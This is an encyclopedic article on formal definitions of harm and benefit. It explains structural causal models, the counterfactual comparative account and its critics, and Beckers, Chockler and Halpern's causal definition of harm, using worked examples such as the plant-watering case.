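# Formal definitions of positive and negative effects of an agent's actions

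## Actions, outcomes and the causal models used to compare them

An action has a positive effect on a person (a benefit) when it makes an outcome better for her, and a negative effect (a harm) when it makes an outcome worse. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to replace this everyday idea with formal definitions. They want definitions exact enough that people who agree on the facts of a case and on what is good for the person will also agree on whether the action benefited or harmed her, and by how much.

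Doctors swear in the Hippocratic oath to do their patients no harm, and a negligence claim fails in court unless the claimant can show harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European AI Act. Yet no definition of harm is generally accepted. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom they quote, considered harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with other notions. Beckers and colleagues instead think that many of the puzzles about harm arise because examples are described without specifying what depends on what, and that a causal model resolves them by making those dependences explicit.

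### What a definition has to supply

An agent takes one action when she could have taken another, so a description of the action must include the alternatives. The person affected by the action may or may not be the agent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep these two roles separate. The preferences that matter are those of the affected person, while the agent may have any aim and may know nothing of those preferences. A thief can therefore benefit his victim by accident.

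The outcome is everything about the result that matters to the affected person, and a utility is a number that measures how good that outcome is for her. Beckers and colleagues represent the whole result with a single outcome variable and score it from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. They use a single variable so that causal links within the outcome do not count as separate effects. For example, if an accident leaves someone with a broken leg and lost wages, the broken leg may well have caused the loss of wages, but both are part of the same outcome. They usually take the utilities from the affected person, though their definition does not require this. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, one could score the result by the parent's idea of what is good for the child.

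Finally, the definitions need a baseline, because an outcome is better or worse only in comparison with something else. Richens and colleagues compare the agent's choice with a default action, such as giving a placebo or following the standard clinical policy. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. They do not require that any particular action would have produced that level.

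### Effect, expectation and blame

Richens and colleagues separate the question of whether an action did have an effect from the question of how large an effect to expect before taking it. A medical example from *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows why. A doctor can prescribe a drug that keeps the patient stable, with utility 0.5, or operate. The operation cures the patient completely, with utility 1, except that with some small probability p the patient dies, with utility 0. Before the operation, its expected utility is 1 − p, or 0.9 if p is 0.1. Afterwards the patient is either cured or dead, so the actual utility is 1 or 0, and any assessment of what the operation did to him has to start from that outcome.

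Whether an agent caused an outcome is a separate question from whether the agent is to blame for it. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, perhaps nobody should blame him. Or perhaps blame should depend, as it often does in court, on what he ought to have known. In a second example, a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen shoots a prisoner, who dies. One marksman has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The one with live bullets killed the prisoner and the other nine had no effect on him, even though all ten had the same knowledge when they fired.

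Responsibility depends on more than knowledge. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if she had control over her action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed that by acting otherwise she could have avoided being responsible for it. Blame also depends on how bad the outcome was, both in itself and compared with the alternative, and on what she would have had to give up to act differently. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* adds the agent's intentions and justification, since marksmen who shoot in self-defense still cause a death but may be less to blame for it. Some theories also measure blame; *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), for example, defines degrees of blameworthiness. A definition of positive and negative effects does not address responsibility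 or blame. Under such a definition, one marksman harmed the prisoner even if he sincerely believed that his rifle held blanks.

### Structural causal models

Saying that an action made things better or worse usually involves a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Structural causal models are the standard way to state such claims exactly. Statisticians also use these models to draw causal conclusions from data, but a definition of harm or benefit uses them for the simpler task of describing a single case whose workings are already known.

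A causal model uses variables to represent things that could have been one way or another. A variable's value represents which way the thing was. Often a variable has only two possible values, 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Some variables have more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill whose flame takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, for off, low, medium and high.

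Equations connect the variables. In the grill, the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, which is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. Unlike the equations of school algebra, these equations have a direction. The gas level and igniter on the right side determine the flame on the left, but the flame does not affect the gas level.

Background variables get their values from outside the model, and a list of those values is called a context. As long as the equations are not circular, the context determines the values of all the other variables. These can be calculated in order, beginning with the variables that depend only on the background variables. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a causal model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists the background variables U, the remaining variables V, and the range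 R of values each variable can take. F contains a function for every variable X in V, which takes the values of all the other variables and returns the value of X.

Suppose now that Cora is away and has left a plant at home. The plant lives (L = 1) if her neighbor Ann waters it (A = 1) or her neighbor Ben does (B = 1), and otherwise it dies (L = 0). Ben keeps an eye on things and waters only if Ann does not. The model has one background variable, U, for whatever it is that decides whether Ann waters, and three equations:

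- A = U
- B = not A
- L = A or B

Written arithmetically, the second equation is B = 1 − A and the third is L = max(A, B). Cora is the affected person, and we can set her utility to 1 if the plant lives and 0 if it dies. In the context U = 1, Ann waters the plant, so A = 1. Ben sees that she has watered it and does not water it himself, so B = 0. The plant lives, so L = 1.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

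An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the grill example, someone might pour in kerosene and light it with a match, which gives a low flame regardless of the knob and the igniter. The meat then comes out rare because its equation still depends on the flame. The gas level stays high because the intervention can affect only variables that depend on the flame, not those that used to determine it.

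That makes an intervention different from an observation. A passer-by who sees Ben with the watering can may infer that Ann did not water, since Ben waters only in that case. But if someone makes Ben water whatever Ann has done, B = 1 replaces B = not A and Ann's watering is unchanged, so A = 1, B = 1 and L = 1. Philosophers call an inference from a supposed event back to its causes "backtracking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the rule against it to David Lewis, who held the past fixed up to about the moment of the supposed event. People do backtrack in ordinary conversation, and Halpern and Pass have defined causation loosely enough to allow it. The definitions of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and *Counterfactual harm* both use interventions, so they do not involve backtracking.

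A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To compute one, we keep the context as it actually was, replace the equation for the action with the alternative we want to consider, and solve the equations again.

To work out what would have happened if Ann had done nothing, we keep the context at U = 1 and replace A = U with A = 0. Ben's equation then gives B = 1, and the plant lives. U = 1 is what led Ann to water, but the intervention overrides that influence while leaving U unchanged. Lewis spoke of a minor "miracle" at this point. Keeping the context fixed ensures that we compare outcomes for the same case. If the weather could change along with Ann's choice, she could be credited with the effects of a rainy afternoon. Richens and colleagues also keep everything the action cannot influence the same in both cases.

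We can also intervene on two variables at once. If we set A to 0 and hold B at its actual value of 0, the plant dies.

| Case | Interventions | A | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann does nothing | A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann does nothing and Ben stays at 0 | A ← 0, B ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row contradicts the story, in which Ben would have stepped in. The model still allows it because an intervention can override any equation, including the one that describes Ben's habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy solves the same equations for an example in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy will throw his if she does not. Its explanation also applies to the plant. Ann's action affects the plant by two routes, one direct and one through Ben, and the two effects cancel out. Holding B at 0 blocks the route through Ben and leaves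 the direct one open. Definitions of benefit and harm differ on whether this row is relevant to what Ann did for Cora.

Three terms from the study of causation describe such cases. An event is a but-for cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it, which can be checked by comparing the first two rows of the table. In preemption, one event brings about a result and thereby stops a backup from doing so, as Ann's watering stops Ben's. In overdetermination, several events occur and each is enough for the result, as when two snipers in an example Beckers uses hit their victim's heart at the same instant. The snipers' equation, V = A1 or A2, has the same form as the plant's. The two cases differ in the rest of the model, where Ben's action depends on Ann's but neither sniper's depends on the other's.

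### Uncertainty and the choice of variables

So far the context has been a known quantity. If Ann cannot be sure that Ben is at home, add a background variable H, equal to 1 if he is, and change Ben's equation to B = H and not A. Say that H = 1 with probability 0.9. If Ann waters, the plant lives for certain. If she does not, it lives with probability 0.9, so Cora's expected utility is 0.9. Once the day is over H has a definite value, and with H = 1 the equations are the original ones again. Probability enters only through the context. For expected harm, Beckers and colleagues start from the same arrangement: they work out the harm in each context separately and then average, weighting each context by its probability. (They also consider weights that differ from the bare probabilities.)

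Chockler and Halpern remark that the equations for a problem are typically obvious, while the choice of variables may not be. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish this from both rocks landing together without extra variables for whose rock hit. The choice of variables also matters in the plant example. If the model leaves out Ben while he is still standing by in the garden, the plant lives whatever Ann does. Its equation becomes L = 1, and the model can no longer represent the bottom row of the table. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened and still get different answers because they use different models. Beckers and colleagues accept that a model does not force a unique verdict, but in their view the two sides need one to say what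 they disagree about.

Doing nothing is represented by A = 0, a value like any other, so the same definitions cover the effects of Ann's failure to water. This matters for cases such as the one Beckers and colleagues mention, in which someone promises to water a neighbor's plants and then does not.

### The suggestion variant

In another version of the story, Ann suggests that Ben water the plant instead of watering it herself, and he does. Let S = 1 if she makes the suggestion. Ben waters exactly when she suggests it, so B = S. The plant's survival depends only on Ben's watering, so L = B. In the actual case S, B and L are all 1. If S is set to 0, Ben does not water and the plant dies, but if B is also held at its actual value of 1, the plant lives.

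In this version, Ann affects the plant only through Ben's decision. The equation B = S means that Ben would not have thought of watering without her and was bound to go along once she spoke, which might be hard to establish in real life. The equation would have the same form if S were a tap and B a sprinkler, because a structural causal model represents what depends on what without distinguishing a person's choice from a mechanical event. Anyone who thinks that Ann does less for Cora by persuading Ben than by opening a tap will have to add that distinction to the model.

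## Comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened

According to the most widely held definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. The account also applies to events, such as illnesses. It concerns overall harm and benefit. In an example from *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018), a rescuer who breaks someone's leg while saving his life harms him in one respect but probably benefits him overall.

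What would have happened otherwise can differ from how things stood before. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines a doctor whose terminally ill patient suffers more after treatment than before it, but less than he would have without it. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, agrees with Norcross that the doctor benefited the patient, so harm cannot simply mean leaving someone worse off than before.

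Beckers and colleagues translate the account into the language of causal models. Let X be the variable for the agent's action and O the outcome. Doing x harms the affected person if there are an alternative action x′ and outcomes o and o′ that meet three conditions:

- C1: the agent did x, and the outcome was o.
- C2: if the agent had done x′ in the same context, the outcome would have been o′. In symbols, [X ← x′](O = o′).
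- C3: the utility of o′ is higher than the utility of o.

The utility of o′ must be lower than that of the actual outcome for there to be a benefit. The conditions determine only whether there was any harm, but the difference between the two utilities is an obvious measure of how much.

In the plant example, Cora's utility is 1 whether or not Ann waters the plant, because Ben would have watered it if Ann had not. C3 therefore fails for both benefit and harm, so Ann neither benefited nor harmed Cora. The case in which neither Ann nor Ben waters the plant does not affect this result, because C2 changes Ann's action while Ben's equation still determines his.

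If Ann instead suggests that Ben water the plant, she benefits Cora by the full 1, because the plant would have died without the suggestion. Few people would expect Ann to get full credit for asking Ben to water the plant but none for watering it herself. Carlson describes a similar case in which a host invites a man to a party, which the man enjoys very much. Without that invitation, the man would have been invited to a concert he would have enjoyed even more, so on this account the host harmed him. One remedy for such cases is to ask whether the action was an actual cause of the outcome, which it can be even if something else would have produced the same outcome without it.

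### Which alternative counts

Ann had only two options. When an agent has three or more, the definition must also specify which of them x′ may be. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, use a much-discussed case against the counterfactual account. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both eyes, but he could also have left Batman alone. Suppose Batman's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 with gas in one eye and 0 with gas in both.

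The conditions given by Beckers and colleagues allow the outcome to be compared with that of any available alternative. Leaving Batman alone would have been better for him, so the Joker harmed him. But if we define benefit in the same way, the Joker also benefited him, since spraying both eyes would have been worse. Any option that is neither the best nor the worst for the affected person then counts as both a harm and a benefit. Carlson considers keeping this definition of harm and saying that an action benefits someone only if no alternative would have been better for that person. But then someone who gives a stranger $1,000 purely out of kindness harms him if she could have given $2,000. Carlson also finds the rule arbitrary, because one could just as well say that only the worst option harms and all the others benefit.

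Other philosophers take x′ to be whatever the agent would otherwise have done, meaning what he does in the closest possible world where he does not do x. The Joker would have sprayed both eyes, so on this view he benefited Batman by 0.5. In a similar example from Norcross, a violent basketball coach chokes someone, but would have attacked her even more savagely if he had not been taking anger-management classes. It is absurd to conclude that he benefited her. The more malevolent an agent is, the more often his cruelties will count as benefits. Likewise, a very generous agent will often count as harming people by helping them, because she would otherwise have helped them more. Eggleston defends the counterfactual account in general but gives up this version of it.

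A third possibility is to compare the action with doing nothing. By this comparison, the Joker harmed Batman by 0.5, as most people would say. The table also includes two cases about golf clubs. In one, Batman keeps a set that he would otherwise have given to Robin. In the other, he gives Robin a very good set instead of the even better one he would otherwise have given, and he could also have kept both.

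| What the agent did | Compared with any alternative | Compared with what he would have done otherwise | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Joker sprays one eye | harm and benefit | benefit | harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs | harm | harm | no effect |
| Batman gives the lesser of two good sets | harm and benefit | harm | benefit |

The last column, where doing nothing is the baseline, fits common opinion best in these cases. But on that baseline, someone who does nothing can never harm or benefit anyone, because her inaction is compared with itself. A neighbor who promises to water the plants and then stays in bed would count as harming nobody. Some philosophers instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been absent. This gives a different result when the agent's mere presence has an effect, as when someone stands still in a doorway and blocks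 another person's escape.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a comparison with doing nothing to handle cases where a backup cause would have produced the same harm. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that his account fails when an agent does several things at once. This could happen if a man hums while he punches someone. Doing nothing would have removed the punch along with the humming, so the account seems to count the humming as harmful. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, traces the difficulties to the assumption that one criterion fits every act. He holds that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the available acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on those questions.

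All these versions also assume that there is a fact about how the person would have fared. Adam Wingårdh denies this in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been. Earlier critics had focused on unusual cases, and Wingårdh thinks those objections have limited force. In a causal model, the equations stipulate what would have happened. For example, writing B = not A assumes that Ben would have watered the plant. If Wingårdh is right, the facts of most real cases would not justify such an equation.

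### The case for the account

Carlson, a critic of the account, calls it simple, elegant and intuitive. The account also explains why death is usually bad for the person who dies. If someone dies in an accident and would otherwise have had many good years, her life as a whole is worse for her than it would have been, even if she felt no pain. The account also treats harm and benefit symmetrically, since reversing the inequality in C3 turns the definition of one into the definition of the other. Johansson and Risberg think the two should have parallel definitions, but Beckers and colleagues doubt that this is always appropriate.

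The account also fits the view that people should choose actions by their consequences, if every option has the same baseline. The benefit of an option is then its utility minus the utility of the baseline. Subtracting the same number from each option's utility does not change the order of the options, so the most beneficial option also has the best outcome. With only two options, the one that benefits the person is always better for her.

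The fit fails when each option has its own baseline, as it does if we ask what the agent would have done otherwise. To judge an action that nobody has taken, Carlson supposes that someone takes it and then asks what would have happened instead. For example, escaping from a labor camp would benefit a person if escaping is better than staying in the camp, even though he is actually free and at home.

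Carlson then describes a game of darts with two boards. Hitting board 1 pays $1,000. A thin ring around it pays $1,200, but the player is not good enough to hit the ring at will. Hitting board 2 pays $100, and missing everything pays nothing. Suppose that if the player hit board 1, it would be true that she would otherwise have narrowly missed it and hit the ring. Hitting board 1 would then leave her $200 worse off than she would have been, so it would harm her. Suppose also that if she hit board 2, it would be true that she would otherwise have missed everything. Hitting board 2 would then benefit her by $100. Yet she has no reason to aim at board 2. The account therefore conflicts with the principle, which Carlson regards as a platitude, that if one available action would benefit you and another would not, you have some reason to choose the first.

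A defender could reply that a player who failed to hit board 1 might have struck the ring or might have missed altogether. Hitting board 1 would then neither harm nor benefit her, but hitting board 2 would still benefit her, so the conflict remains. Comparing only intentional actions does not help either. Carlson adds a third board that pays $2,000 and a fourth that pays nothing, and supposes that the player would have aimed at the third if she had not aimed at board 1, and at the fourth if she had not aimed at board 2. Comparing both actions with a common baseline avoids the problem, which is a reason to use such a baseline even though it is hard to choose.

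### Failing to benefit

In a case devised by Bradley, Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, and Batman would otherwise have given them to him, so C1 to C3 hold and Batman harmed Robin by this definition. Bradley thinks that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin and did not harm him.

Feit (2019), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, accepts that such cases involve harm, which he calls preventive harm, and argues that we can explain away the intuition that they do not. He also thinks this is consistent with various views about how much harm matters morally. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) replies that his defense fails. It criticizes the strategy of saving the account by giving harm a smaller role in ethics than philosophers usually do. Johansson and Risberg find it unclear whether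 Batman harms Robin. Batman's decision stops Robin's life from getting better but leaves him exactly as well off as if Batman had not acted at all.

The account does not imply that every failure to benefit someone is a harm. Justin Klocksiem, one of its defenders, imagines that Clark idly wonders whether to give Jimmy a $50 bill and decides against it. If Clark had not made that decision, he might have kept dithering or forgotten about it. Jimmy would then have been no better off, so the decision did not harm him. In a causal model, this reply works only if a variable separates deciding against the gift from forgetting about it. If the action variable has only the values "gives" and "does not give", the only alternative to not giving is giving, and Clark harms Jimmy. The reply does not help with the golf clubs, because in that story Batman would have given them away.

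Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, gives another answer for that case by distinguishing the existence of harm from responsibility for it. On this view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman does not do him harm. To do harm, an agent must be causally or morally responsible for a "final" harm, meaning one whose harmfulness does not depend on a further harm it produces. For example, stubbing a toe is harmful because of the pain that follows, while the pain is a final harm. An agent is causally responsible only if he starts the chain of events that leads to the final harm or contributes substantially to it, and Batman's part was passive. He is morally responsible only if he violates an obligation, and Batman had no obligation to give Robin anything.

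Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) raise several objections in *Doing Harm*, one of them linguistic. A person who performs a kick kicks, and a person who gives a shout shouts, so if Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, he harms Robin. A technical definition could perhaps depart from ordinary grammar here.

Their objection about final harms is harder to answer. Klocksiem needs Batman's decision to be harmful because of some further event, but Robin feels no pain and just carries on with his old clubs. The only plausible candidate is a negative event, such as Robin's not being as happy as the new clubs would have made him. But if absences of this kind count as events, people suffer harm whenever they do not receive a benefit, and at almost all other times too. Even if Clark had given Jimmy the $50, Jimmy would still have suffered the harm of not receiving $1,000. Klocksiem himself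 thinks it important that the account avoids this result.

Beckers and colleagues keep the comparison but also require that the outcome fall below a default utility. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so being without them does not put him below the default, and Batman has not harmed him.

### Comparisons between named alternatives

The right alternative for comparison may vary with the context in which people discuss the case. Klocksiem took this view earlier, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). In one of his examples, two men separately decide to attack a third. The first breaks the victim's legs. The second, who had planned to kill him, finds him injured and leaves him alone. If the first man acted out of malice and didn't know of the other's plan, Klocksiem would compare the broken legs with a case in which nobody attacks the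 victim, and so count them as a harm. If the first man knew of the plan and broke the victim's legs to save his life, Klocksiem would compare them with the murder and count them as a benefit. Carlson objects that whether someone has suffered harm should depend mainly on facts about that person, and much less on what the attacker intended.

Norcross goes further in *Morality by Degrees* (2020). He holds that the only basic facts are comparisons between named alternatives, such as that an action is worse for a person than one alternative and better than another. People can still call an action harmful, but they mean that it was worse than the alternative appropriate to their conversation. In his example, his father's will leaves him half of an estate, all of which he would have inherited if there had been no will. In a conversation about his plans for investing the whole estate, it is true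 that the will harmed him. In a conversation about what a bad son he has been, the natural comparison is with inheriting nothing, so it is true that the will benefited him.

Norcross argues that doing nothing cannot serve as the baseline in every case. He imagines a scientist who has connected a victim to a machine with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button, the victim will suffer the greatest agony. Button 99 makes the agony slightly less, and each lower number reduces it a little further, down to button 0, which spares him completely. The scientist hands the controls to a visitor, who presses 99. The victim suffers less than he would have if she had done nothing or never come, so by either comparison she has benefited him. Norcross thinks she plainly harmed him, since she could have pressed 0.

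Eggleston accepts that she benefited him, though only slightly. Only a monster would deliberately choose 99, but an action can benefit someone without reflecting well on the agent. As the doctor's treatment showed, an action can also cause suffering and still be a benefit if it prevents worse suffering. Eggleston also reverses the example. Vincent will enjoy the greatest possible pleasure unless somebody presses a button, and Angela presses the one that reduces it slightly. She seems to have harmed him a little, even though she could have taken away all his pleasure.

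In another variant, the machine has eleven extra buttons, ten of which would cause worse agony than pressing nothing. Pressing 99 now looks more like a benefit. If it is a benefit on Norcross's view, then adding buttons that nobody presses has turned a harm into a benefit. If it is still a harm on that view, Eggleston finds the verdict even less plausible than before.

Eggleston's other arguments concern language. If Norcross is right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called that action harmful, and what I said was true, but the action was not harmful." Competent speakers know that "I" and "here" refer to different things on different occasions, but nobody seems to have noticed that "harm" does too. Eggleston concedes that the dispute is mostly a clash of intuitions.

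The two sides agree about what each button would do, and that pressing 99 is better for the victim than pressing nothing and worse than pressing 0. Once we specify x′, C1 to C3 express such a comparison. The two sides disagree about whether one alternative has a special status that allows us to drop the "compared with" and simply say that the visitor harmed the victim.

Bradley points out that almost every action is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. If harm exists only relative to an alternative, an agent will do harm whatever she does, and nobody can obey a rule against harm. This is not a problem for Norcross, because his version of consequentialism ranks actions from better to worse and forbids none of them. But a doctor who has sworn to do no harm needs to know which alternative to compare her actions with.

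### Harm without a comparison

Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, define harm without any baseline. An action harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain or injury, whatever state she would otherwise have been in. As expected, the Joker causes harm under this definition, since gas in one eye is bad in itself. Batman does not, because having no new golf clubs is not a bad state.

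The non-comparative definition is attractive for actions that bring a person into existence. Suppose parents conceive a child who will have a painful illness but a life worth living. If they had not conceived her, she would not have existed, so it is hard to say that they made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If harm depends only on her illness, we can say that her parents harmed her. Gardner (2014) also wants to explain such cases in terms of harm, but she rejects the non-comparative definition, as do Matthew Hanser, Judith Thomson and Bradley.

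One of Shiffrin's cases shows how the two approaches differ. Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and accidentally breaks Betty's arm. A broken arm is a bad state, so on the non-comparative account Veronica harmed her. On the counterfactual account, Veronica benefited Betty if the only alternative was to let her drown, but if Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm, the rescue was worse than that alternative. Beckers and colleagues represent the disagreement by letting the variable for the rescue take either two values or three.

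The main difficulty for the non-comparative account is explaining why death is a harm. A painless killing normally puts the victim in no bad state before she dies, and most philosophers think that being dead is not a bad state either. The account therefore implies that killing someone painlessly does not usually harm her. The counterfactual account avoids this implication because it counts the good years she has lost.

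One could repair the non-comparative account by calling a state bad if the person would have been better off without it, but this brings back the comparison and applies it to the state instead of the action. Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample in which a hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease. The first ninety-nine have pills that would make him moderately well off. The last has a pill that tastes of strawberries and would make him slightly better off than the others would. The first fan gives him her pill and so causes him to be moderately well off. According to Johansson and Risberg, the closest possibility in which he is not in that state is the one where he gets the strawberry pill and is better off. The repaired account therefore implies that the fan who cured him harmed him.

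### Bradley's proposal to drop the notion

Bradley reviewed the main accounts and concluded in 2012 that moral theory should stop using the notion of harm. He wanted a definition that matches clear cases, explains what all harms have in common and shows why harm matters, and he found none. He also suspected that people are more likely to call an action harmful when they think it is wrong, which would distort the judgments that philosophers use to test definitions.

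Johansson and Risberg answer that the failure of existing definitions does not prove the notion incoherent. If harm were a jumble of unrelated conditions, a definition that used only one of them should count too few things as harms, but some existing definitions fail because they count too many. For example, they imply that keeping the golf clubs harms Robin. And if moral disapproval distorts some judgments about harm, philosophers have a reason to discount those judgments when they conflict with an otherwise good definition.

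Their own definition is that an event harms a person if it adversely affects her well-being. The Joker's spray does this, and the fan's pill does not. They offer no analysis of "adversely affects", and they argue that neither causation nor counterfactual comparison captures it. They accept that their definition does not settle unclear cases, such as the golf clubs. The definition may well be true, but two people who agree on every equation and utility in the plant example could still disagree about whether Ann's watering positively affected Cora's well-being, and they could not use the definition to work out the answer.

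## Requiring the action to be an actual cause

The counterfactual account gives Ann no credit for keeping the plant alive, because Ben would have watered it if she had not. The same reasoning can imply that an attack was harmless or even beneficial. Carlson imagines that someone punches him, and that a baseball bat would otherwise have hit him and injured him even worse. On the counterfactual account the punch benefited him, which many people would call plainly false. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a drone bombs a camp of civilian refugees whom a nearby rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so on this account the bombing did not harm them.

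These are cases of preemption, which caused the same trouble for theories of causation. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have, the bottle would have shattered without her throw, but she still broke it. David Lewis used such cases to argue that one event can cause another even if the second would have happened anyway. According to Beckers and colleagues, everyone now accepts this conclusion. They therefore base their definition of harm on a definition of causation that can handle preemption.

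### Keeping some facts as they were

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The definition applies the but-for test while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In the bottle example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

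Beckers and colleagues put this version into a contrastive form, which names an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the effect. X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than O = o′ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, such that the outcome would have been o′ instead of o if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept the values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w](O = o′).
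- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The set W may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test. A single event that is a but-for cause is therefore always an actual cause, but the reverse is not always true.

Ann's watering is an actual cause of the plant's survival but not a but-for cause, because Ben would have stepped in if she had done nothing. Let W contain only B, so that AC2 allows us to hold B at its actual value, 0. With A set to 0 and B held at 0, the plant dies. So Ann's watering the plant, rather than doing nothing, caused it to live rather than die.

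AC3 matters only when X stands for several variables. If someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes, and a fire starts, AC3 removes the sneeze from the cause. Some causes need more than one variable, as with the two snipers who hit their victim's heart at the same instant, where V = A1 or A2. If either sniper had held his fire, the other's shot would still have killed the victim, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. Neither shot is therefore a cause by itself, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each shot part of a cause.

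The 2001 definition also allowed the variables in W to take values that they did not actually have, so one could suppose, for instance, that Billy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl needed a further condition to prevent Billy's throw from counting as a cause too, and even then the definition counted some events that plainly were not causes. Suppose one guard loads a second guard's gun, the second guard does not shoot, and a third kills the prisoner with his own gun. Loading the second guard's gun counted as a cause of the death, because it would have made a difference if the second guard had fired and the third had not. The 2005 revision corrected this, but if a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, it still wrongly counted the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival. The modified definition avoids both errors because it does not allow one to suppose a shot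 that nobody fired or a poison that nobody added.

In a harder variant of the coffee story, an assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. The assassin may want to make the bodyguard look good. Let A = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, B = 1 if the coffee contains no poison, and L = 1 if the drinker lives. Then B = not A and L = A or B, as for the plant, so the antidote is an actual cause of the drinker's survival. Halpern finds this unreasonable, because the bodyguard only neutralizes a danger that he set off. Halpern's remedy, from his work with Christopher Hitchcock, is to ignore any contingency that is much less normal than what actually happened. Adding poison when there is no antidote is abnormal because it contradicts the story.

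But Ann's credit also depends on a contingency that contradicts the story, in which Ben leaves the plant dry although Ann has not watered it. Anyone who wants to credit Ann and not the bodyguard has to explain why this contingency is more normal than one in which someone poisons the coffee. They may be able to, since people forget to water plants far more often than they poison coffee, but the equations do not contain this information. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that people can judge causation differently in cases with the same structure. They set the problem aside because it concerns causation in general, not harm specifically.

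### From causing to harming

According to causal accounts, an action harms someone if it causes a state of affairs that is bad for her. They differ on what counts as bad. In Thomas Bontly's contrastive version from 2016, an event harms a person if that event, rather than some contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first state than in the second.

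Beckers and colleagues note that none of the causal accounts in the literature defines "cause" formally. Their own definition stays close to Bontly's but uses AC1 to AC3 for the causal part. In place of states of affairs they use values of the outcome variable O, each with a utility u, and they add a default utility d. If the agent did x and the outcome was o, then x harmed the affected person if there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ that meet two conditions:

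- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action strictly harmed her if the same x′ also meets a third:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have led to with nothing else held fixed.

H2 is the formal counterpart of Bontly's account, and H1 is the main addition. Because of H1, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. The definition takes d as given, and people may disagree about what d should be.

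H1 compares the outcome with a default, but the definition also needs H2, which compares the outcome with an alternative. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a disease that surgery can relieve only for a time. The default for a patient, as for anyone, is to be alive and healthy, so even a successful operation causes an outcome below the default. It would be wrong to say that the operation harmed her, and H2 keeps it from counting as harm because she could not have had a better outcome.

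H3 concerns cases in which the alternative would have led to something even worse. Intuitions about these cases vary, so Beckers and colleagues define both harm and strict harm. The two rarely differ, and can do so only if the outcome variable has at least three values and the better outcome in H2 appears only when we hold some variable fixed. If W is always empty and we drop H1, the definition reduces to conditions C1 to C3 of the counterfactual account.

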